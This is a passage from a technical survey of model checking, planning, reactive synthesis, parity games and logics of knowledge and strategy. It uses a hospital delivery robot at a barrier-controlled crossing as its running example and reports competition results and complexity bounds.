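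Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed in 1992 that planners should look for a satisfying assignment instead of a proof. Armin Biere and colleagues applied the same idea to model checking in 1999, under the name bounded model checking. Both methods make k + 1 copies of the state variables, s₀ to sₖ, and give a satisfiability (SAT) solver a formula of this form:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

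In the formula, I describes the initial states and T describes the possible transitions. A satisfying assignment is a counterexample if B describes a violation, or a plan with at most k steps if B describes the goal and each action has one outcome. Both cases are the same search, because a plan is a counterexample to G ¬goal.

T must also specify what does not change. Later versions of the planner did this compactly by reversing the frame axioms. The reversed axioms specify that if the barrier changed, the robot operated it, so they don't have to list every action that leaves the barrier alone. Each fact needs two such axioms, one for becoming true and one for becoming false, however many actions there are.

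For the look-and-go rule, let B be crossing ∧ in. With k = 0 the formula is unsatisfiable, because the robot starts at the dock. With k = 1 the solver can make both "crossing" and "in" true in s₁, which is the collision from the first example.

A violation of F ward is an infinite run, so the formula must describe a loop. The part with B becomes

(T(sₖ, s₀) ∨ … ∨ T(sₖ, sₖ)) ∧ ¬ward(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬ward(sₖ).

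Under the barrier rule, k = 1 is enough. The solver sets s₀ to (dock, out, open) and s₁ to (dock, in, closed), which has a transition to itself. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis note that Kautz and Selman's work already implied the method for safety properties but did not cover properties like F ward.

They also report that by 2009 the method could handle a circuit with 9,510 memory elements and 9,499 inputs. The formula had four million variables and twelve million clauses, and the solver found the shortest error, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. Solvers handle formulas of this size through clause learning.

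If the formula is unsatisfiable, no violation occurs within k steps, but one may occur later. For the barrier rule, k = 3 is enough to decide safety, because every reachable state is at most three steps from the start. In general, such a bound is hard to compute from a compact description, and it can be very large, such as 2ⁿ − 1 for the binary counter.

### Refining an abstraction automatically

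A counterexample found in an abstraction may be spurious, meaning that the real system has no such run. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses spurious counterexamples to choose which facts to add to the abstraction. For the barrier rule with a hundred people, it could proceed as follows:

1. **Abstract.** Keep only the robot's location and whether anybody is in the crossing. This leaves six states.
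2. **Check.** The model checker reports a collision: (dock, nobody), (crossing, nobody), (crossing, somebody).
3. **Replay.** In the real system the barrier is open at the start, so the robot spends its first step closing it and cannot enter the crossing. The counterexample is spurious.
4. **Refine.** The abstract state (dock, nobody) merged a state where the barrier is open with one where it is closed. Add the barrier's position, which gives twelve states.
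5. **Check again.** No run leads to a collision, so the rule is safe.

The final model has twelve states instead of 7.6 × 10³⁰. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis trace the idea to Robert Kurshan's earlier technique for circuits, and name Microsoft's SLAM project as one of many software model checkers that use it. The loop must end on a finite system because each refinement splits at least one abstract state, but in the worst case it ends with the original system. It may never end on an infinite system.

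### Proving safety without unrolling

Aaron Bradley's IC3, published in 2011, uses a SAT solver to look for an inductive invariant, with each query covering a single step. In the earlier proof about the barrier rule, the condition p, "if the robot is in the crossing, everyone is out", was not inductive until a person added that the barrier is closed. IC3 can find this addition automatically.

It maintains a sequence of conditions F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ describes the initial states, and each later Fᵢ is true in every state reachable within i steps, and possibly in others. Each Fᵢ implies p. After checking that no violation occurs within the first step, IC3 sets F₁ to p and repeats the following:

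1. Look for a state s in Fₖ that has a successor violating p.
2. If there is one, look for a predecessor of s in Fₖ₋₁. If that exists too, look for its predecessors one level lower, and so on. A chain that reaches an initial state is a counterexample.
3. If s has no such predecessor, the system cannot reach s within k steps. Add a clause that excludes s, but first remove as many details from it as possible, so that it also excludes similar states.
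4. When Fₖ contains no more states like s, begin Fₖ₊₁ with p, and copy into it every clause that still holds one step later. If two neighbouring conditions are now equal, they are an inductive invariant and p is proved.

Under the barrier rule, the only state in F₁ with a bad successor is (crossing, out, open), because someone may enter while the robot closes the barrier. This state has no predecessor, since the rule never opens the barrier. IC3 may simplify the clause excluding it to "the robot is not in the crossing", which is true after one step. But this clause does not carry over to F₂, since the robot can enter the crossing on its second step. The same bad state therefore appears again, and the simplest clause that works is now "if the robot is in the crossing, the barrier is closed". This clause carries over to F₃, so F₂ and F₃ are equal. The clause and p together form the invariant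 from the earlier proof.

The clause is the same with a hundred people, because the simplification removes every mention of them. IC3 depends on such short clauses, and if an invariant needs exponentially many clauses, it can run out of time or memory like the other methods. In planning, an inductive invariant that excludes the goal proves that no plan exists, which a bounded search cannot do by itself.

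### Satisfiability as model checking

These methods can also test whether requirements conflict, an approach Kristin Rozier and Moshe Vardi studied in 2007. To test whether an LTL formula φ is satisfiable, a model checker checks whether a universal model satisfies ¬φ. The universal model has a state for every combination of the facts in φ and a transition from every state to every state, so its runs include every possible sequence of facts. If the model satisfies ¬φ, no run satisfies φ. Otherwise, the counterexample is a run that satisfies φ.

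The hospital's requirements N, E and B use only the facts "crossing" and "ward", so their universal model has four states and sixteen transitions. This model satisfies ¬(N ∧ E ∧ B), which confirms that the three requirements conflict. For N ∧ E alone, the model checker can return the run in which the robot is at the ward from the start.

A formula with n facts gives 2ⁿ states, but their compact description is only n variables and no rules, so the difficulty lies in translating the formula. Rozier and Vardi found that BDD-based tools clearly outperformed SPIN combined with the available formula-to-automaton translators, many of which were unreliable research prototypes. Model checkers thus came to be used for validity checking, which model checking had replaced for finite systems.

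### Plans that allow for the person

Unrolling does not solve the delivery robot's planning problem, because an assignment describes only one run and the robot has to handle every possible run. In 2003 Alessandro Cimatti, Marco Pistore, Marco Roveri and Paolo Traverso published algorithms that compute policies with the set operations of BDD-based model checking. The algorithms work with state-action pairs.

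The search for a weak plan starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds every state with an action that *can* lead into the set. The search for a strong plan works the same way but adds a state only if it has an action whose outcomes *all* lie in the set. Both searches record the action that justified adding each state. They stop when the set includes the start state, in which case a plan exists, or when the set stops growing, in which case none does.

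The algorithm for strong cyclic plans works by elimination:

1. Begin with every possible pair of a state and an action.
2. Remove pairs that may lead to a state which is neither a goal nor covered by a remaining pair.
3. Remove pairs from which the remaining pairs offer no path to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. If the start state has no pair left, no plan exists.
5. Work backwards from the goal, and for each newly reached state keep only actions that can lead to a state already reached. This removes actions such as waiting for no reason.

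For the crossing robot with one person, the goal is any state with the robot at the ward, and the two collision states are forbidden. Six other states remain, with 20 possible pairs. Step 2 removes five of them: driving forward from the dock unless the person is out and the barrier closed (three pairs), and staying or closing the barrier while in the crossing with the barrier open (two pairs). The goal is reachable from all 15 remaining pairs, so step 3 removes nothing. The results are:

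| State | Strong plan | Strong cyclic plan |
|---|---|---|
| (crossing, out, open) | forward | forward |
| (crossing, out, closed) | forward | forward |
| (dock, out, closed) | forward | forward |
| (dock, out, open), the start | none | close the barrier |
| (dock, in, open) | none | close the barrier |
| (dock, in, closed) | none | wait |

The strong algorithm adds both crossing states to its set in the first round and (dock, out, closed) in the second. It then stops, because every safe action in the other states may leave the person inside. The start state is not in the set, so no safe strong plan exists.

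The last column is the policy that the algorithm computed from the model and the goal. It matches the barrier rule except in (crossing, out, open), a state that the robot never reaches from the start. Under the rule, the robot would stop there to close the barrier and risk a collision, whereas under the computed policy it would drive on to the ward. The policy still relies on the person leaving eventually.

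### What the tools can solve

The most recent Hardware Model Checking Competition took place in October 2025. In *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) report selecting the safety problems from a collection of 20,532, after removing those that every entrant could solve within ten seconds. The solved counts therefore understate how often the tools succeed on ordinary designs. Each tool had 16 processor cores, 120 GB of memory and one hour per problem.

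| Track | Problems | Best tool | Solved | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, single bits | 330 | rIC3 | 274 | 99 | 175 |
| Safety, bit-vectors | 330 | rIC3 | 267 | 97 | 170 |
| Safety, bit-vectors and arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 | 55 | 110 |
| Liveness, single bits | 264 | nuXmv | 220 | 107 | 113 |

The top two rows cover the same problems in two formats. Bit-vectors group bits into numbers, arrays model memory, and liveness properties require something to happen repeatedly. rIC3 is built around IC3 and runs several methods in parallel.

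The organisers also ran BtorMC, which HWMCC's *Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025) describes as a simple bounded model checker. On the problems with arrays, it found 53 counterexamples, almost as many as Pono's 55, but only 13 proofs to Pono's 110. On those without arrays, it found 70 counterexamples to rIC3's 97, and 48 proofs to rIC3's 170. Unrolling is thus a good way to find errors, but proofs need invariants or something similar.

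For single-bit safety problems, an answer counted only if an independent program confirmed it by replaying the counterexample or checking a certificate for the proof. An inductive invariant is a good certificate because checking it takes only one-step queries. Across the single-bit tracks, solving took 900 hours and confirming the answers took 33. The checks rejected 23 of 833 counterexamples and 9 of 992 proof certificates, so even strong model checkers sometimes give wrong answers or bad evidence.

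The Model Checking Contest uses Petri nets, which represent a concurrent system as tokens moving between places. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,953 instances of 147 models, and the largest of the new models has 130,004 places. Together, the tools computed 79 per cent of the requested values. Tedd, which uses decision diagrams, was the most successful tool on questions about the whole state space, such as how many states it has. Tapaal computed the most values for reachability, CTL and LTL formulas, including 13,900 CTL values that no other tool found. It searches states explicitly, but it simplifies the net and the formula first and uses a form of partial-order reduction.

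For planning, the best comparison across methods is Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*. They collected 29 planners that had done well in the International Planning Competition between 1998 and 2023, and ran them on the same computers with 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per problem. The problems came from 42 domains, with sizes adjusted to challenge modern planners:

| Planner | Competition year | Problems solved |
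|---|---|---|
| BlackBox2 (satisfiability) | 1998 | 42 |
| Fast Forward | 2000 | 537 |
| LAMA | 2008 | 644 |
| Madagascar (satisfiability) | 2014 | 380 |
| Mercury | 2014 | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

Apart from the two satisfiability planners, these programs rely mainly on heuristic search, which explores states in order of their estimated distance from the goal. Fast Forward estimates this distance by ignoring everything that actions delete. With positive preconditions, this simplified problem belongs to one of Bylander's polynomial classes, so the planner can solve it at every state it visits. Satisfiability planners need a copy of every fact for every step, which probably explains much of their disadvantage on large problems with long plans. The comparison also counts a plan of any length as a success.

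No planner is best on every domain. System R, a planner from 2000, solves all 30 problems in Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, while almost no other planner solves more than 20. SimPlanner, from 2002, solves roughly twice as many Satellite problems as recent planners do.

All these planners assume that each action has one outcome. The numeric tracks of the International Planning Competition (2026) added quantities to the state, which could include a battery's charge, but did not add an environment that makes its own moves. A planner that wins these competitions could plan the robot's route from the dock to the ward, but it could not represent the person in the crossing.

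## Controllers that must win against their environment, since 1989

A controller for the crossing robot must meet its specification whatever the person does. Alonzo Church posed the general problem in 1957. The specification is a formula about inputs, which the environment sets at each step, and outputs, which the controller sets. Church asked for a method that takes only the formula and either returns a circuit that satisfies it on every run or reports that none exists. Researchers call this task synthesis, and they call a formula realisable if a controller for it exists.

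Realisability is stronger than satisfiability. Suppose a bell must ring exactly one step before the person is in the crossing, written as G(bell ↔ X in). For any sequence of the person's movements, some sequence of rings satisfies this, so the formula is satisfiable. No controller can produce those rings, because it would have to know what the person will do next.

Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game. The environment and the controller take turns setting their facts, and the controller wins if the resulting run satisfies the formula. For formulas of monadic second-order logic, Büchi and Landweber proved that one of the two players always has a winning strategy, that an algorithm can determine which, and that the winner needs only finite memory. So if a specification is unrealisable, the environment has a strategy that defeats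 every controller. But the method relied on the same translation into automata that makes Büchi's decision procedure for this logic impractical.

### From a formula to a game

In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed what the problem costs for LTL. Their method has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, which may have exponentially many states.
2. Make the automaton deterministic, which may add a second exponential.
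3. Let the controller and the environment play on the automaton's states. In each round both set their facts, and the automaton moves to the next state.
4. Decide who wins, and read the controller off the winning strategy.

Model checking can skip the second step. Its automaton may guess, because one accepting run is enough to establish a counterexample. In a game, however, the environment can wait for the guess and then make it wrong. For example, the two-state automaton for F G p has to guess when p has become true for good, and an opponent who controls p can make p false one step later.

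Since no deterministic Büchi automaton exists for F G p, the second step also needs a different acceptance condition. Pnueli and Rosner used one introduced by Michael Rabin. Most current work uses the parity condition, which gives each state a number called its priority and accepts a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Two states are enough for F G p. The automaton enters the state with priority 1 whenever p is false and the state with priority 0 whenever p is true. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) calls parity conditions a canonical form for the objectives that arise in formal analysis, because LTL and similar logics translate into deterministic parity automata.

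A doubly exponential number of states can be unavoidable, as the following example shows. Visitors show a robot badges with n-bit numbers, one bit per step. At some point someone asks about one number, and the robot must answer whether it has already seen that badge. The formula is short because it can compare two numbers bit by bit. A nondeterministic automaton can guess at the start which number the question will be about and track only that one, which takes roughly 2ⁿ states. A deterministic automaton must store the whole set of badges seen so far, and so must the controller. With n = 10, there are 1,024 possible badges and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets. A computer can store such a set in 1,024 bits, but a synthesis method that lists the controller's states one by one cannot finish in practice.

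Synthesis for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, whereas satisfiability is only PSPACE-complete. With more than one controller, synthesis can be undecidable. In 1990 Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can decide whether suitable controllers exist for a system of two controllers that cannot communicate and that each receive inputs the other cannot see. The proof uses a formula that requires each controller to print successive configurations of a Turing machine, starting when its own private signal arrives. Since neither controller can tell how far the other has got, each can be sure of satisfying the formula only by printing the true computation, even though the formula compares the two printouts only when one is a step ahead. Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe later showed that the problem is undecidable if two controllers each have information from the environment that the other lacks, as two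 delivery robots with separate cameras and no radio link do, and decidable otherwise.

### The crossing robot as a game

The robot must satisfy G ¬(crossing ∧ in) and F ward. In each step it chooses its action first, because it cannot see whether the person is about to enter. The person then chooses among the possible outcomes.

The backward search for a strong plan has already shown that the environment wins. The search stopped before it reached the start state, so no controller can guarantee the delivery.

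Now let the hospital assume that the person is out infinitely often, so that the robot must satisfy

G ¬(crossing ∧ in) ∧ ((G F out) → F ward).

The backward calculation again proceeds in rounds, but it can now also add states where the robot waits. In each round we add the largest group of states that each meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that the robot has an action that is certain to lead to a state from an earlier round. The second is that the person is in the crossing and the robot has an action that is certain to lead either to a state from an earlier round or to another state in the same group. Waiting within a group is harmless because a run that waits there for ever violates the assumption.

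| Round | States added | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the four states at the ward | stay |
| 2 | (crossing, out, open), (crossing, out, closed) | forward |
| 3 | (dock, out, closed) | forward |
| 3 | (dock, in, closed) | wait |
| 3 | (dock, in, open) | close the barrier |
| 4 | (dock, out, open), the start | close the barrier |

From (dock, in, closed), waiting leads back to the same state or to (dock, out, closed), and both belong to round 3. The start state joins in round 4, so the robot has a winning controller, which is the barrier rule on the states the robot can reach. Without the assumption, the same robot has no winning controller.

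### A cheaper class of specifications

Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar turned this kind of calculation into a general method in 2006. Their class of formulas, generalised reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), has the form

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ),

where the a's are assumptions about the environment and the g's are goals for the controller. Separate rules state which steps each side may take. The crossing robot fits this form, because it can stay at the ward once it gets there, so a controller can guarantee F ward exactly when it can guarantee G F ward.

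The GR(1) algorithm works directly on the N states of the game, without building a deterministic automaton, and takes time proportional to N³. This removes one of the two exponentials, but N can still be exponential in the number of variables. The algorithm can store its sets of states as binary decision diagrams. From 2007, Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues used it to generate controllers that let mobile robots react to their sensors.

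The tradeoff is that GR(1) is less expressive. It cannot require the robot to eventually stay in a given place for good (F G ward), and it cannot state the stronger kind of fairness needed in the example of the trolley in the way.

### Winning by breaking the assumption

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a controller can also win by making the assumption fail. The robot cannot do this in the original model, because a person inside can leave at any step. Suppose instead that the barrier also blocks the way out, so that the person can leave only if it was open when the step began. The robot closes the barrier, the person enters during the same step, and the robot waits. The person is locked in the crossing for ever, so G F out is false and the formula is true. The barrier rule is therefore a winning controller, even though the medicine never arrives.

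Synthesis tools don't rule out controllers that win by preventing the environment from satisfying its assumptions. They may even be more likely to produce them, since such controllers are often simpler than ones that do the job. In 2019, Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck proposed fixing this for GR(1) by requiring that the environment can still satisfy its assumptions at every point of every run. Their algorithm needs one more level of nested iteration than the original but has the same asymptotic complexity.

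A controller that meets this stricter requirement exists for the barrier that locks people in. If the person is inside when the barrier closes, the robot repeatedly opens and closes it. The person can leave during any closing step, and once they do, they are outside a closed barrier and the robot can cross. Holding the barrier open for longer would not work, because the person could leave and then come back in as it closes.

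This remedy covers only assumptions that the controller can break. If the person stays in the crossing for reasons unrelated to the robot, the robot still waits for ever and counts as correct.

### Runs that end

The other way to avoid the full difficulty of LTL synthesis is to consider only tasks that finish. In 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi studied LTL on finite runs, often written LTLf, and in 2015 they solved its synthesis problem. An ordinary finite automaton can recognise the runs that satisfy an LTLf formula, and the textbook method of tracking sets of states makes it deterministic. The controller then only has to reach an accepting state, so backward labelling decides the game in time linear in the size of the game.

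The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete on finite runs, because the badge example still applies. Working with finite runs helps in practice because finite automata are much easier to make deterministic and to minimise than automata on infinite runs.

This form of synthesis includes planning with full observation and several possible outcomes per action. The controller's outputs are the planner's actions, the inputs it receives from the environment are the outcomes of those actions, and the simplest specification is F goal, meaning that the goal is eventually reached. A planner can also handle a richer goal, such as visiting the pharmacy before the ward and never entering the kitchen, by combining the states of the planning problem with those of the formula's automaton.

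Fairness assumptions no longer work as intended on finite runs. On a run that ends, G F out and F G out both mean only that the person is out at the last step. If the hospital keeps the formula (G F out) → F ward and lets the robot decide when to stop, the robot can close the barrier and check whether the person is out. If so, it makes the delivery. Otherwise it stops without delivering, and the formula is true because the last state violates the assumption.

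In 2020, Shufang Zhu, De Giacomo, Vardi and a colleague argued that assumptions about the environment should range over infinite runs even when the agent's task is finite. They also gave a method for handling simple fairness assumptions without full LTL synthesis. Strong cyclic planning implicitly makes a similar assumption, that an action repeated forever in the same state will eventually produce each of its possible outcomes.

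### Parity games and the modal μ-calculus

For full LTL, the last step of synthesis is to solve a parity game. The players, Even and Odd, move a token along the edges of a finite graph. Each vertex has a priority and belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge when the token is there. Even wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Van Dijk (2024), in *Reproducing parity game algorithms with Oink*, describes these games as central to practical LTL synthesis.

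The crossing game, with its fairness assumption, is a parity game with 32 vertices. Twelve are states, where the robot (Even) chooses an action, and twenty are state-action pairs, where the person (Odd) chooses the outcome. The ward states and the two collision states only loop to themselves. The collision states have priority 1, as does every state where the person is out and the robot has not reached the ward. All other vertices have priority 0. A run in which the robot waits for ever while the person is inside has highest priority 0, so the robot wins it.

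Solving parity games is also equivalent to model checking the modal μ-calculus, which Dexter Kozen introduced in 1983. This logic has the operators ◇ ("in some successor") and □ ("in every successor"), and uses μ for least fixpoints and ν for greatest fixpoints. EF ward becomes μZ.(ward ∨ ◇Z), and AG p becomes νZ.(p ∧ □Z). LTL, CTL and CTL* translate into the μ-calculus, though sometimes into much longer formulas.

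To check such a formula, we let Even argue that it is true and Odd that it is false. Each vertex of the game pairs a state with a subformula. Even chooses at ∨ and ◇, and Odd chooses at ∧ and □. When play reaches a variable such as Z, it returns to the fixpoint formula that introduced Z. Least-fixpoint variables have odd priorities and greatest-fixpoint variables have even ones, with higher priorities for outer fixpoints.

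With the barrier rule, Even wins the game for EF ward by moving from the start state a to c, d and then e, where "ward" is true. In the game for AF ward, which is μZ.(ward ∨ □Z), Odd chooses the successors. Odd moves to b and stays on its loop, where the person never leaves, so play returns to Z for ever. Z has odd priority, so Even loses. The labelling algorithm gave the same two answers.

The translation also works in the other direction. A μ-calculus formula with one fixpoint per priority can express "Even wins from here". The table of rounds for the crossing robot shows the step-by-step evaluation of such a formula, which has a greatest fixpoint inside a least one. Both translations take polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for either problem gives a fast algorithm for the other.

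### Quasipolynomial time

The winner of a parity game can always win with a memoryless policy, one that depends only on the current vertex. Checking such a policy takes polynomial time. Both "yes" and "no" answers therefore have short proofs, so the problem of deciding who wins is in NP ∩ coNP. If it were NP-complete, NP and coNP would be equal, which few complexity theorists expect. Most suspect that a polynomial algorithm exists, but for decades the best bounds on running time were of the form n^√n.

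Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain and three colleagues made the breakthrough in 2017 with *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm keeps a very short summary of the play as it proceeds. A chain is a sequence of moments in the play where the highest priority between each moment and the next, inclusive, is even. If a chain has more moments than the game has vertices, some vertex must repeat, so the play has closed a cycle whose highest priority is even.

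The summary records chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on moments. For each chain it stores one number, the highest priority since the chain ended. Two chains of equal length can merge into one of twice the length, as in carrying in binary addition, so about log n entries are enough. With m priorities, there are roughly n to the power log m possible summaries. The player Even now only has to reach a summary that contains a long enough chain, and backward labelling can decide whether she can force this. The method takes at most about n to the power (log m + 6) time in total.

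Such a bound is quasipolynomial, meaning that its exponent grows only like a power of log n. According to *Favorite Theorems* (2024), the result carries over to model checking for the μ-calculus. It does not bring LTL synthesis below 2EXPTIME, because the game itself can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Games with payoffs

A specification can also set requirements for a controller's long-run performance, such as a limit on the robot's average energy use per step. In a mean-payoff game, every move has a payoff, and one player maximises the long-run average while the other minimises it.

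Parity games are a special case. In a game with n vertices, replace priority p by the payoff (−n)ᵖ. On any cycle that visits each vertex at most once, the highest priority outweighs all the others together, so the average payoff is positive exactly when that priority is even. In the crossing game, priority 0 becomes 1 and priority 1 becomes −32, so any such cycle with a bad vertex has a negative average.

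Simple stochastic games, which Anne Condon studied in 1992, add vertices where chance picks the next edge. The question is whether one player can reach a target with probability above one half. Mean-payoff games reduce to these, so an algorithm for simple stochastic games can be used to solve all three kinds.

The 2017 method did not extend to games with payoffs. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) wrote that new techniques were probably necessary, then added a note in proof because OpenAI had announced a quasipolynomial algorithm. The result was part of OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, which Fortnow (2026) described the next morning in *Open No More*. Fortnow's index, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), groups quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games as one family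 of results.

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, independently developed a more general method that also applies to simple stochastic games. The value of a vertex is the maximum of its successors' values at one player's vertices, the minimum at the other's, and the average at a chance vertex. The list of all d values is therefore a fixed point of a function on d numbers. Applying the function repeatedly converges to this point, but it can take exponentially many rounds.

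Soleymani and Farina instead keep a cube that contains the fixed point. For each coordinate, they solve two smaller problems, each with at most half of the coordinates, to determine which of two opposite faces they can safely move inwards by an eighth of the cube's width. The answers are reliable only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face, so the algorithm takes a majority vote over many of them. For the accuracy that games require, the running time is 2^(c(log d)³) for a constant c.

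The value of a vertex in a mean-payoff game measures how well each player can do from there. Dorfman and Zwick proved that even when we know the value of every vertex, finding strategies that achieve these values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. This holds even if we also know an optimal strategy for one of the players. They cite a similar result by Oliver Friedmann for parity games, where knowing that the robot can win from every state doesn't make it easier to find a controller that wins.

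### Is there a polynomial algorithm?

In *Attractors Is All You Need* (November 2025), van der Heijden claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, with a running time proportional to n²(n + m) for n vertices and m edges. An attractor is the set of vertices from which a player can force the token into a given region, which is what backward labelling computes. Van der Heijden introduced a new type of attractor and proposed using it to remove regions with a known winner until the graph is empty.

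The claim warranted caution from the start, because in 2019 Tom van Dijk had constructed a family of games on which a wide range of attractor-based algorithms take exponential time, though a new kind of attractor could in principle escape that bound. Specialists have not accepted the claim. Eleven months later, Soleymani and Farina still cited quasipolynomial algorithms as the known result for parity games, and they listed finding a polynomial-time algorithm for their more general problem among the field's central open questions. Whether polynomial-time algorithms exist is best regarded as an open question for parity, mean-payoff and simple stochastic games.

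For games with payoffs, theory has begun to explain why old algorithms do well in practice. Policy iteration, which starts with arbitrary policies and repeatedly improves them, is usually fast, but researchers have built games that make it take exponential time. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, showed that if we scale the payoffs of any deterministic mean-payoff game to lie between −1 and 1 and add a little random noise to each, a version of policy iteration solves the resulting game in polynomial time with high probability. The time also grows polynomially as the noise shrinks. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, proved a stronger result, that the *average* time over the noise is polynomial.

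This explanation applies to energy costs, which come from measurements, but not to parity games, where the payoffs (−n)ᵖ differ by enormous factors. After scaling, even slight noise would outweigh the payoffs for low priorities and change who wins.

### What synthesis tools can do

Since 2014 an annual competition, SYNTCOMP, has compared synthesis tools on shared problems. Strix led on LTL specifications for several years. It builds the automaton and the game piece by piece and stops as soon as the part it has built is enough to determine the winner. In 2024 SemML took the lead in the tracks where a tool only has to decide whether a controller exists. It works similarly but uses machine learning to choose which part of the game to explore next. A poor choice slows the tool down but cannot make the answer wrong, because the tool still has to solve the part of the game it has built.

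The competition also includes problems that supply the deterministic parity automaton as input. Van Dijk and colleagues reported in 2024 that their tool Knor solved all 288 of these in under a minute, and they focused on making the resulting circuits smaller. When the input is a formula instead, the slow step is translating it into the automaton, where the two exponentials arise, so a polynomial algorithm for parity games would do little to speed up the process.

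## What agents know and can bring about: logics since 1991

Synthesis treats everything outside the controller as one opponent. But a hospital contains several agents with their own sensors and choices, and some of them will cooperate. Epistemic logic describes what each agent knows, and strategic logics describe what a group of agents can bring about.

### Knowing that the crossing is clear

As in Halpern and Vardi's 1991 manifesto, the formula Kᵢ φ ("agent i knows φ") means that φ is true in every state that looks the same to i as the current one.

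Suppose a nurse watches a screen that shows the robot and the barrier but not the person, while the robot follows the barrier rule. The screen looks the same in b (dock, in, closed) and c (dock, out, closed), and different in each of the other three reachable states. Kₙ out, "the nurse knows that the person is out", is therefore true in a, d and e, and false in b and c. In d the robot is in the crossing, and the nurse knows that the person is out because the rule lets the robot enter only when nobody is there. If people can climb over the barrier, (crossing, in, closed) becomes reachable and looks the same as d, so in d the nurse no longer knows that the person is out.

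Formulas can also describe knowledge about knowledge. In c, a robot that sees everything knows that the nurse does not know whether the person is out, so Kᵣ ¬Kₙ out holds. A fact is common knowledge in a group if it is true in every state reachable from the current one by a chain of steps, each between two states that some member cannot tell apart. In d, "out" is common knowledge between the robot and the nurse. If two robots coordinate over a radio that may lose messages, each acknowledgement adds one level of "I know that you know", but no number of acknowledgements produces common knowledge.

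Model checking is in P with or without common knowledge, since checking common knowledge takes only a graph search. The complexity of validity checking depends much more on the language. With one agent, a satisfiable formula has a model with at most one more state than the number of K's in the formula. An algorithm can guess this model, so satisfiability is NP-complete and validity is coNP-complete, as Richard Ladner proved in 1977. With two or more agents, the model may need exponentially many states, but an algorithm can explore one branch of nested possibilities at a time, and no branch is longer than the nesting depth of the K's, so validity is PSPACE-complete. Common knowledge removes this limit on branch length, much as repetition does in PDL, and makes validity EXPTIME-complete. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses gave both results for multiple agents in a 1992 survey.

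### What a group can enforce

In 1997, *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, introduced ATL, a logic that made it possible to name the agents responsible for an outcome. ATL replaces the path quantifiers of CTL with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a group of agents. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p is true in a state if the members of A have strategies that eventually make p true, whatever the other agents do. All agents choose their moves at the same time, and the combination of moves determines the next state.

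Take away the crossing robot's barrier, so that the person can enter or leave at every step. Six states remain, and safe arrival is the formula (¬(crossing ∧ in)) U ward. The algorithm works backwards from the ward, as for CTL, but adds a state only if the group has a combination of moves that leads into the set whatever the others do:

| Round | Added for ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ | Added for ⟨⟨robot, person⟩⟩ |
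|---|---|---|
| 1 | (ward, out), (ward, in) | (ward, out), (ward, in) |
| 2 | (crossing, out) | (crossing, out) |
| 3 | none | (dock, out), (dock, in) |

From the dock, the robot alone cannot guarantee reaching (crossing, out), because the person can enter or stay inside during the same step. The robot and the person can guarantee it together if the person leaves or stays out while the robot drives. A fairness assumption would not help the robot, since even a person who leaves again and again can enter just as the robot drives.

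CTL covers only the two extreme groups, with E corresponding to all agents acting together and A to the empty group. Alur and colleagues illustrate what this misses with a protocol for shared memory. An earlier check used E to require that every processor can always eventually read and write. That formula guarantees access only if all the processors cooperate, whereas the ATL version guarantees it to one processor whatever the others do.

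Sometimes neither side can force the result. Suppose the robot and a visitor meet in a corridor and each steps left or right at the same moment. They pass only if both step to their own right or both to their own left. The robot has no strategy that guarantees passing in one step, and the visitor has none that guarantees a blockage. If they moved in turn, one of them could force the result.

### The cost of more expressive strategies

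ATL requires a group directly in front of every temporal operator. ATL* drops this restriction, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ ((G F out) → F ward) is a formula of ATL* but not of ATL. Strategy Logic, which Fabio Mogavero, Aniello Murano and Moshe Vardi introduced, gives strategies names and lets a formula use the same strategy in several places.

The robot without a barrier shows why this is useful. It can avoid collisions on its own by staying at the dock, and it can arrive safely with the person's help. Both ATL formulas are true at the start, but they rely on different strategies. The hospital may want a single strategy x that is safe whatever the person does and also reaches the ward if the person cooperates:

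∃x (∀y G ¬(crossing ∧ in) ∧ ∃y F ward),

where y is a strategy for the person. No such x exists without the barrier, because any strategy that ever leaves the dock risks a collision. With the barrier, the barrier rule is one.

For explicit models with full information, the results are:

| Logic | Model checking | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic logic, one agent | in P | coNP-complete |
| Epistemic logic, several agents | in P | PSPACE-complete |
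| Epistemic logic with common knowledge | in P | EXPTIME-complete |
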